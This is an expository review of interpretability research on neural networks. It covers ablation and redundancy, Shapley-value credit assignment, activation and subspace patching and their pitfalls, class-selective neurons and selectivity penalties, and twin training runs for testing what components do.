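Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found strong redundancy in a language model where a quarter of each feed-forward layer consisted of units designed to compute logical combinations such as "A and not B". One unit separated common function words, such as "the", from content words, but disabling it changed the prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats. Zeroing the logical units in every layer at once increased the loss by 5.16 nats, while the effects of zeroing them one layer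 at a time added up to about 3.5 nats. Zeroing the same number of ordinary units increased the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the effect was not specific to the logical units.

Oskin then removed the distinction between function words and content words from the layer's output, wherever it came from. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. The network relied on the distinction, but not on the single unit that displayed it most clearly. For redundant networks, Oskin advises ablating directions instead of units. Ablating a direction tests something slightly different, though, because a direction usually combines the contributions of many neurons.

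Mueller's second problem concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. But the boulder did not save the hiker, who would also have survived if it had never moved. The same can happen in a network. Suppose neuron b copies neuron a, and the output is 1 + b − a. When a = 1, the output is 1. Setting only b to 0 lowers the output to 0, so the output depends on b, and b depends on a. Yet setting a to 0 leaves the output at 1, because b also falls to 0. Finding out how a network computes something therefore requires measuring a neuron's effects on later neurons as well as on the output.

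### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, gives redundant neurons a share of the credit. It starts with all neurons removed, puts them back one at a time, and records how much the output changes when each returns. A neuron's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_R [V(S_i(R) ∪ {i}) − V(S_i(R))]

Here n is the number of neurons, R is an order in which the neurons return, S_i(R) is the set of neurons that return before neuron i, and V is the output with only a given set of neurons in place. For min(1, a + b), there are two orders. In each, the neuron that returns first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each neuron's average is therefore 0.5, and the two values add up to the full output of 1.

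*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) presents Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis, a general tool built on this idea. There are far too many orders to try them all, so the tool estimates the average from a random sample.

In one experiment, networks with 200 hidden neurons were trained to recognize handwritten digits, and each neuron was scored on its contribution to accuracy. Removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without it. This suggests that the networks trained without the penalty relied on more neurons. In networks of up to about 50 neurons trained without the penalty, the size of a neuron's weights was almost uncorrelated with its importance.

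The team also applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", which are large blocks of a layer rather than single neurons. Sampling 1,000 orders took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

A Shapley value is an average, and very different mechanisms can have the same average. In each of these networks, a = b = 1 and both neurons have a Shapley value of 0.5:

| Output formula | Intact | One neuron removed | Both removed |
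|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (a + b)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Either neuron is enough with min(1, a + b), but both are necessary with min(a, b). Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions cannot reveal such dependencies and propose analysing pairs. One can compare the effect of removing both neurons with the sum of the effects of removing each separately. The joint effect is 1 for both functions, but the separate effects add up to 0 for min(1, a + b) and 2 for min(a, b).

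The method also has the problem of the replacement value, because Dixit and colleagues remove a neuron by setting it to zero. In the network with the constant neuron c, if c and x are the only players and x is 1, each gets half the credit, even though c carries no information.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

The interpretability company Goodfire gave a riddle about *The Lion King* to the language model Qwen3-32B, which answered "Scar". After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

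Yavuz investigated these questions with similar riddles in three smaller models. In one riddle, the model has to name who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, which requires getting from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the simpler question of who the main character is, copied the activations of 12 neurons into the run on the full riddle, and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba". For each riddle, Yavuz chose the 12 from the neurons with the largest measured or estimated effects. Twelve neurons have 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

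| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddles where patching all 12 flips the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* riddle | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped riddles with two separate subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Effect on the group's own riddle | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect on other riddles | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

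The last two rows show median effects. Each effect is measured as a share of the original margin between the right answer and the intermediate one, so an effect above 1 flips the answer. Changing twelve random neurons never flipped an answer.

The neurons' effects were roughly additive. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, though a subset's combined effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the plain sum predicted. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold.

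Additive effects can explain why separate subsets each sufficed. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 2 points, and patching any one of four neurons lowers that margin by slightly more than 1. Patching any two then flips the answer, so two separate pairs each suffice, although no neuron duplicates another the way a and b do in min(1, a + b). Consistent with this, separate sufficient subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, and in 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation. Either way, such alternative subsets are weak evidence for the redundancy that Mueller had in mind.

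The groups transferred well to other wordings of the same riddle. Subsets with strong effects on one wording also had strong effects on the others, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. The groups had little effect on other riddles. In the capital-city experiment, by contrast, zeroing the nearly constant neurons affected every question. Whether transfer supports a claim therefore depends on the claim. For example, changing neurons that carry information about one film should not have the same effect on questions about geography.

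Copying activations from a different riddle into the same neurons also removed 85% to 92% of the margin in the median case, so much of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from inserting "Simba". The study was small, with at most 11 riddles per model, and a "smallest subset" is the smallest only among the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected. The results show that certain changes to these neurons, often to fewer than 12 of them, are enough to flip an answer, but not that the network needs any particular group to answer correctly.

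### Activations that no input produces

Patching an activation from one input into the network's run on another can create a state that no input produces. Suppose that, over all inputs, the activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the run on the second gives (1, 1), which no input produces because it is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc.

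Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching single neurons will eventually produce abnormal states, given enough pairs of inputs. The only exception is when the normal activations fill a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes, so that every combination of normal values is also normal. They also found abnormal states with three other common methods. Scaling activations carries an obvious risk of producing abnormal states too, and they cite experiments that multiplied activations by up to 15.

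An abnormal state is harmless if its abnormal features don't affect later layers. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. The choice of pathway may not matter to an engineer who only wants to steer the output, but it does matter to a researcher who wants to know how the network normally computes its answer.

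### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave a simple example of a misleading pathway. It concerns subspace patching, which changes a weighted combination of neurons instead of one neuron. Their network has three hidden neurons:

- h1 = x, with weight 0 to the output
- h2 = 0 on every input, with weight 2
- h3 = x, with weight 1

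The output is 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3, which equals x. Only h3 carries the signal. On an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1), so h1 + h2 is 1. On an input of 5, h1 + h2 is 5. Patching this value into the first run along the direction h1 + h2 divides the increase of 4 equally between the two neurons, giving activations of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The output is the same as if the patch had replaced the signal, but h3 has not changed. The inputs differed in h1, which has no effect on the output, and the patch transferred half of that difference to h2, which is normally inactive. Patching h1 or h2 alone would not have changed the output.

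Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired change. In their task, the input describes Mary and John going to a store and John giving a bottle of milk to someone, and the correct next word is "Mary". In the hidden neurons of one layer, the method found a direction that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing all the layer's hidden activations increased the preference by 8% instead. They concluded that the method had created a pathway instead of finding an existing one.

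Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" and regarded such directions as facts about how networks distribute information over many neurons. They also argued that testing a direction by removing its ineffective part can reject genuine directions. Even h3 has such a part, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. By their calculation, patching only the rest of h3's direction moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

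That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the standard formula for patching along a direction requires, gives an output of 5. But doing the same for the supposedly illusory direction h1 + h2 also gives 5. In a network with a single output, the effective part of every direction lies along the same line, so the test cannot separate genuine from illusory directions. The objection therefore holds for this toy network, though for a different reason than the calculation suggests. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the distinction between the three neurons is artificial there, since one can redescribe the hidden layer so that the directions exchange roles.

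Wu and colleagues also considered the GPT-2 result too weak to interpret, because patching the direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. They pointed out that a percentage reduction in preference can look large when almost nothing has changed, as when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. In GPT-2, however, the right name began with average odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction in preference brings these to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real change even though it seldom flips the answer.

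Both teams found that the hidden neurons in this layer carry little information about the order of the names. They also both found a much more effective direction in the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their outputs. Patching it changed the chosen name in about 70% to 75% of cases, and removing the ineffective part made little difference in Makelov and colleagues' test. The teams disagreed about what to conclude when a patch works at a place that the network does not normally seem to use. Makelov and colleagues' caution seems right for claims about the network's normal computation, because a successful patch alone does not establish them.

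Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, later tested how easily researchers can detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and made sure these stayed inactive on all the test prompts. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

On a task about gendered pronouns, misleading interventions, which worked through a planted pathway, tended to put activations closer to the nearest normal activation than other successful interventions did. A large distance from normal was therefore a poor sign that an intervention was misleading. Liu and Chen detected misleading interventions better by forcing neurons in later layers back into their normal ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. But this test was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

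Searches that optimize a direction were especially likely to succeed through hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways showed up as abnormal activity in single neurons, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes were due mostly to the pathways. A search has much less freedom to find a hidden pathway when a researcher chooses the neuron in advance.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions seemed to depend on abnormal activity in later neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the genuine signal. Misleading pathways therefore seem uncommon in ordinary patching experiments, although the available test would miss some of them.

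### Did the network have to learn this neuron?

Even a perfect intervention on a trained network can't show whether the network had to learn a neuron it now needs. For example, the later neuron subtracts 5 because neuron c always supplies 5. Setting c to zero leaves that subtraction in place and the signal disappears, so the trained network needs c. But if c had been missing from the start of training, gradient descent could have left out the subtraction, and the later neuron would have passed on x just as well.

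The same limit applies when researchers switch off neurons that respond mainly to one class of images. The loss of accuracy shows how much the finished network depends on those neurons, but not how well it would have done if it had never developed them. To find that out, researchers have to train the network again with the neurons disabled or altered while it is still learning, as they have done with attention heads.

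## Do networks need the class-selective neurons they learn?

In networks that classify images, many neurons are class-selective, meaning they respond much more strongly to one class, such as cats, than to the others. This seems to suggest that the neuron helps the network recognize that class. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a large and growing literature that catalogues what individual components respond to. Between 2018 and 2023, several teams tested whether networks need their class-selective neurons, first by removing neurons from trained networks and later by changing the training itself. Their conclusions changed with almost every new method.

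### The selectivity index

Most of these teams used an index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience:

SI = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max + ε)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_−max is its average activation over all other classes. The tiny number ε, a later addition, prevents division by zero when a neuron never activates. In a convolutional network, the neuron's activation is averaged over its feature map.

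Suppose a neuron's average activation is 6 on cats, 3 on dogs, 2 on cars and 1 on ships. Then μ_max is 6, μ_−max is 2, and the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron with the same average for every class scores 0, and a neuron that responds only to cats scores 1.

A neuron with a low selectivity index can still carry a lot of information about the class. If there are ten equally common classes, a neuron that outputs 1 on every image from five of them and 0 on the rest has an index of only 0.38, but its activation always halves the list of possible classes, which provides 1 bit of information. A neuron that outputs 1 for a single class and 0 for the rest has an index of 1 but provides only 0.47 bits on average. The index also depends on the neuron's baseline. Adding 10 to every activation of the cat neuron lowers its index from 0.5 to 0.14, although a later layer could subtract the 10.

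### Removing one neuron at a time

Morcos and colleagues set single neurons to zero in trained networks and measured how much the loss on test images rose. If the networks depended mostly on class-selective neurons, removing those neurons should have done the most damage. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes, removing selective neurons again did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

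Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without batch normalization, a technique that rescales each neuron's activations during training. Networks trained with it had less selective neurons and lost less accuracy when neurons were missing. They suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such neurons might mislead researchers. The comparison is weak evidence of harm, because batch normalization changes much about training besides selectivity.

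### Losses in single classes

Removing one neuron can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on a few classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a neuron that responded to beds from a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. The overall effect is small because a loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points. Accuracy on a few classes also rose slightly when a neuron was removed.

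In the network's last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half the neurons lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, the largest drop would look bad even if the changes were random, so this figure needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues provided one by removing random directions, each a mixture of many neurons, from the same layer. Removing single neurons lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing random directions did.

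They then removed several neurons one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal hurt a given class most. The class lost about 28 points on average after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some neurons are important for most classes, others for particular classes and some for none.

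Researchers disagree about how well a neuron's selectivity predicts its importance to a class. Zhou and colleagues called selectivity a good predictor of the largest accuracy loss that removing a neuron causes in any single class. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original ablation study, put the correlation at only about 0.22 and noted that many highly selective neurons were unimportant. Selectivity was more useful for predicting *which* class would lose the most accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on neurons from three networks, using each neuron's selectivity for every class. On neurons from two other networks, it picked the worst-hit class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

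### Removing neurons in groups

To allow for redundancy between neurons, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked neurons and removed them cumulatively, starting from the top or bottom of the ranking. They used small, fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, and averaged each result over 35 or 50 training runs. One ranking used mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class. Another used a different measure of class selectivity, the largest difference between a neuron's activity on one class and its activity overall:

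max_y D_KL(P(T | Y = y) ‖ P(T))

Here T records whether the neuron is active, Y is the class, and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

Ranking all neurons in a network together gave results that resembled those of Morcos and colleagues. Neither measure reliably identified the important neurons, and removing the neurons with the *least* information about the class could do more damage than removing random ones. When each layer was ranked separately, the relationship between these measures and importance was usually positive, and removing the most informative or selective neurons in a layer did the most damage.

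Amjad and colleagues explain the reversal by Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Later layers contain more selective neurons, but they also contain more redundancy, so each neuron matters less. A made-up network with three neurons in each layer shows the effect:

| Layer | Selectivity of its neurons | Damage when each is removed |
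|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Second | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, the more selective neuron is more important, but across all six neurons the rank correlation between selectivity and importance is −0.54. The layer is a confounder because it affects both.

This explanation accounts for only part of the conflict. Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately, and in their CIFAR-10 network the relationship was still negative in early layers and absent in later ones. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only weak correlations when they used it in their own networks. The two teams also studied different kinds of networks and measured selectivity differently, so their results may not generalize to each other's cases.

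Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the teams measured different things. Removing one selective neuron can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged but sharply reduce accuracy on one class, and the same removal can matter much more once similar neurons are gone. However, these experiments all ablated neurons that a network had already learned, so they could not show whether it had to learn selective neurons.

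### Training against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what the network was trained to do. They added a term, called a regularizer, to the loss:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log(ŷ_c) − α·μ_SI

The first part is the usual classification loss, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class c. In the second part, μ_SI is the average selectivity index, taken first over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many neurons don't dominate. The average leaves out the output layer because its neurons have to be class-selective.

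A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, lowering the average selectivity by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.1. Raising the probability of the correct class by about 10% on every image, for example from 0.50 to 0.55, would reduce the loss by about the same amount.

For each setting, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different random seeds. They used two residual networks, ResNet18 and ResNet20, whose shortcuts carry information past groups of layers, and a simpler convolutional network, VGG16. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

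| Network and images | Usual selectivity | Selectivity with penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
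| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

With a penalty on class selectivity (α = −1), ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. ResNet20 did equally well with its selectivity reduced 2.5-fold, and lost only about two percentage points when the penalty removed nearly all of it. These networks evidently learned more selectivity than they needed, and the excess seems to have reduced ResNet18's accuracy.

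Rewarding selectivity harmed all three networks, even at the smallest α tested. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos checked two other explanations for the harm. The reward left ResNet20 with many dead neurons, which never activate, and this could have reduced its capacity. But accuracy barely recovered when they used an activation function that prevents dead neurons. A neuron can also get a high selectivity index by responding to very few images. But when ResNet20's accuracy had fallen by 5 points, most of its neurons still responded to more than 80% of images.

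The penalty's effect also depended on which layers it was applied to. Applying it to the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on ResNet20's. Applying it to the last three improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, over a narrow range of α, and reduced ResNet20's. Selectivity therefore seems less necessary in early layers than near the output.

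Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single neurons is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. There is strong evidence that these networks did not need as much selectivity as they usually learn, but it is less clear that they could do without any, since the most extreme penalties reduced accuracy. Because the experiment changed selectivity by adding a penalty to the loss, part of ResNet18's gain could also come from some other effect of that penalty.

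### Did the selectivity just move?

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation c is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and another's activation d is the reverse. Both neurons have a selectivity index of 1. If the network replaces them with p = 2c + d and q = c + 2d, each new neuron has an index of only (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.33, but the next layer can still recover the cat signal exactly, as c = (2p − q)/3. The penalty would then have rearranged the network's information without removing any.

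Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty had only spread selectivity over combinations of neurons. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations while ignoring differences that remixing, rescaling or shifting can undo. If the penalty had only spread selectivity, a penalized network should differ from an ordinary one about as much as from another penalized network with a different seed. It differed more from the ordinary one at every penalty strength on ResNet20 and at all but the weakest on ResNet18. The penalized networks' activations were therefore not just a remixed version of the usual ones.

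This doesn't show that selectivity had changed, but the second check tested that. For each layer, they searched for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. They also shifted the activations along each direction so that the lowest was zero, which stops a constant baseline from hiding selectivity. The highest selectivity they could find fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of neurons as well.

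The penalty did not eliminate class selectivity, though. The best directions were always more selective than the single neurons, and in the last two convolutional layers the penalty hardly changed the selectivity of these directions. Some selective combinations have to remain in those layers, because the output layer calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations it receives. The penalized networks still represented the classes, but this was much less clear from their single neurons.

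### Selectivity in the first epochs

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the course of training to find out why networks learn so much selectivity if they don't need it. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network with four main blocks of layers, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell in the first three blocks and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last block.

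They also removed neurons from networks saved at different epochs. In the first and third blocks, removing the most selective neurons first did more damage early in training than later. This pattern was less clear in the second block. At every epoch, however, removing neurons from these three blocks in random order did even more damage. Removing the selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones only in the last block.

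The main experiment used the penalty of Leavitt and Morcos with α = −20, applied only to the first three blocks and repeated with five seeds:

| When the penalty was active | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start of training | clearly lower accuracy, with no recovery within 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | accuracy close to that of ordinary networks |
| Only during the first four epochs | lower accuracy at first, but recovery by about epoch 20 |

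The same penalty was nearly harmless if the network first trained for one epoch without it, and harmful otherwise. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that class-selective neurons are essential early in training, and that those in the early and middle layers of finished networks are left over from this period. They suggest that the network at first behaves almost like a single linear layer, so later layers can use class-selective signals from earlier ones as a crude shortcut. In support of this, they found that early and late layers represented images much more similarly in the first epochs than afterwards. They acknowledge that they do not know how early selectivity would help training succeed.

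### A need for selectivity, or damage from the penalty?

The experiment shows that a strong penalty from the start impairs training. The network may need selective neurons early in training, as Ranadive and colleagues believe, but the penalty could also do general damage while the network is easily disturbed.

The penalty was strong. With α = −20, lowering the average selectivity by 0.1 reduces the loss by 2, as much as making the correct class about seven times as probable on every image. A network that gives equal probability to all 1,000 ImageNet classes has a classification loss of about 6.9, so reducing selectivity by 0.35 would lower the total loss about as much as learning to classify every image perfectly. At the start of training, when the network has learned almost nothing, the penalty could easily outweigh the classification loss. After one epoch, the network has learned useful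 features, and losing them would increase the classification loss.

Weaker penalties did less harm. With α = −1 from the start of training, accuracy was about the same as without a penalty, while penalties of α = −5 and stronger clearly reduced it. Leavitt and Morcos also penalized selectivity from the start in most of their experiments, and ResNet18 improved. Reducing early selectivity is therefore not always harmful, although a mild penalty may leave as much of it as the network needs.

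The network's recovery after the penalty ended is also evidence against a strict need for selectivity in the first epoch. The network caught up within about 16 epochs, but it should have remained worse if it had missed a brief, unrepeatable chance to learn something. Ranadive and colleagues cite earlier work in which corrupted training data in the early phase did cause permanent damage. Their network may still have needed selective neurons at some point, since selectivity could have risen once the penalty was gone. Measuring selectivity during the recovery would help to test this.

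Raising selectivity in the early epochs was also harmful. With α = 10 or 20 during the first four epochs, the index in the first three blocks rose close to 1 and accuracy fell well below normal. Even α = 1 during a single early epoch, applied to all four blocks, reduced accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues infer that the network normally learns about the right amount of selectivity. But changes in both directions would also be harmful if any large disturbance at this stage damages training. Both changes also made the network predict a few classes too often during the first epochs.

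Results from smaller networks also cast doubt on whether the harm comes from suppressing the early rise in selectivity. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity rose early only in the last two of the four blocks, and the rise was smaller. If suppressing that rise caused the harm, one might expect less harm in these networks. Yet a penalty of α = −20 from the start still did more harm than one from epoch 5. The comparison is only suggestive, because some early rise still occurred.

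Early training is also sensitive to changes unrelated to class selectivity. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) describes research showing that many important aspects of learning, including a critical period, happen within the first iterations or epochs. Ranadive and colleagues mention work on other regularizers that also made little difference when introduced only after the early phase.

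These results make general damage at least as plausible an explanation as a need for selective neurons. A better test would compare the selectivity penalty with one that disturbs the activations equally strongly in the first epoch but doesn't change selectivity. If only the selectivity penalty impaired training, the case that networks need selective neurons would be much stronger. Plotting final accuracy against the selectivity that networks reached in the first epoch would also help, because α sets the strength of the penalty but doesn't measure how much the network changed.

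### What later studies add

Later studies of selective neurons have mostly addressed different questions. *Feature contamination* (2024) applies a slightly modified index to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The index measures how unevenly CLIP's neurons respond to different classes, but does not test their causal role.

Robinson (2025) studied why networks develop specialized neurons that resemble those in brains. Such neurons can appear even in layers without a nonlinear activation function, and whether they emerge depends on how the network trains, not strictly on its architecture. This is consistent with selectivity being a by-product of learning, but the study was about similarity to brain recordings and did not test whether the networks needed these neurons.

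*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) defends the study of single neurons for a different reason. It describes a small network that sorts four data points into two groups. When the groups are far apart along one input direction, the network learns to use that direction and needs only two hidden neurons. When they are close together, it learns to use a separate neuron for each data point. The neurons' responses show which solution the network has learned. This is compatible with the penalty experiments, because a neuron's selectivity can show how one network solves a task even if another network could solve it equally well without selective neurons.

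## How can training be rerun to test what a component did?

Researchers tested whether networks need class-selective neurons by using the selectivity penalty to change how the networks learn. More often, researchers study development by saving checkpoints during an ordinary training run, measuring the same things in each and looking for events that happen together. The best experiments that go beyond observation mostly concern attention heads, but the same methods apply to neurons.

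### What a series of checkpoints can't show

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" has occurred in a text, the head makes "Potter" more likely when "Harry" comes up again. Language models develop these heads quite suddenly during training. At about the same time, their loss drops sharply and they get better at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that the heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying.

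The timing fits that claim, but a common cause could also explain it. Suppose that at step 1,000 an early layer starts to record which word came before each word. Induction heads depend on this information and appear at step 1,100. Some other in-context ability also depends on it and appears at step 1,200, but doesn't use induction heads. Rerunning training with new seeds would produce the same order every time, which would make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

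Researchers can also ablate a component in each saved checkpoint. This gives causal evidence about how each checkpoint works, but not about how training turned one into the next. If the component becomes more important during training, that could be causing other changes in the network or merely happening alongside them.

### Twin runs

Twin runs are two training runs that share starting weights, data order and settings, and differ only in an intervention. If the intervention begins partway through training, both runs continue from the same checkpoint. That checkpoint must include the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the position in the data. The runs are identical up to that point, so no earlier event can explain a later difference between them.

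Sharing a seed also makes the comparison more precise. If final accuracy varies between seeds with standard deviation σ in both conditions, and the results of twins have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference within a pair is 2σ²(1 − ρ). With σ = 1 point and ρ = 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.63 points, compared with 1.41 for unrelated runs. The benefit shrinks as the twins diverge. Even a trivial change can make two runs diverge, so one pair cannot show whether a difference comes from the intervention or from this divergence. An experimenter needs several pairs, and preferably a control intervention that disturbs training about as much without changing the component.

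How many seeds to use also depends on the question. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that averaging over seeds treats the details of each run as noise. Averaging suits a claim about what a training procedure tends to produce, but a claim about one particular model needs a rerun that matches that model's original run except for the change being tested.

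Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used this design to test the claim about induction heads. They trained two billion-parameter language models with the same seed and settings. In one, they left out the loss on every word the model could have predicted by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair of words. This removed 31.7% of the training signal and most of the reward for learning to copy. In a control run, they left out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen words.

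After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5% and the altered model 13.3%. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads rose above 80% on a test of induction-like attention early in training, and then their scores declined. In the altered model, only one head ever passed 80%, and it developed gradually.

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that call for a new answer instead of a copied one, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries paired with their capitals. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the examples in the prompt never contained the correct answer, the altered model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models became able to do these tasks at similar points in training.

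This kind of in-context learning therefore doesn't require induction heads to appear suddenly, at least in models of this size. The heads could still contribute to it in an ordinary run, and the altered model never entirely lost the ability to copy, although its accuracy on repeated sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's by the end of training. The main comparison used one seed, but two more seeds on different hardware gave similar trends. The control run stopped at step 5,000, so later side effects remain possible.

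### What each intervention disturbs

Changing the data or the loss changes what is useful for the network to learn. Other interventions act directly on a component, and a very small example shows how they affect the rest of the network. The example has an input x = 1 and two neurons, with a1 = w1·x, a2 = w2·x and a score of y = v1·a1 + v2·a2. Both w's start at 1 and both v's at 0.5, so the score is 1, while the desired score is 2. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent raises v1, the output weight of neuron 1, from 0.5 to 0.6. The table shows what happens to v1 when the experimenter intervenes only on neuron 2.

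| Intervention on neuron 2 | What it holds fixed | v1 after one step | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of a2 added to the loss | nothing | 0.60 | all weights that affect a2, including those in earlier layers |
| Activation clamped at 2 | the activation | 0.55 | the error from which every other weight learns |
| Incoming weight frozen | the neuron's response to a given input | 0.60 | later layers, which have to adapt to a neuron that can't adapt to them |
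| Gradient blocked at the activation | nothing in the forward computation | 0.60 | earlier layers, which no longer learn through this neuron |
| Removal for a limited period | the activation, at zero | 0.65 | other neurons, which take over its work, and the whole network again when it returns |

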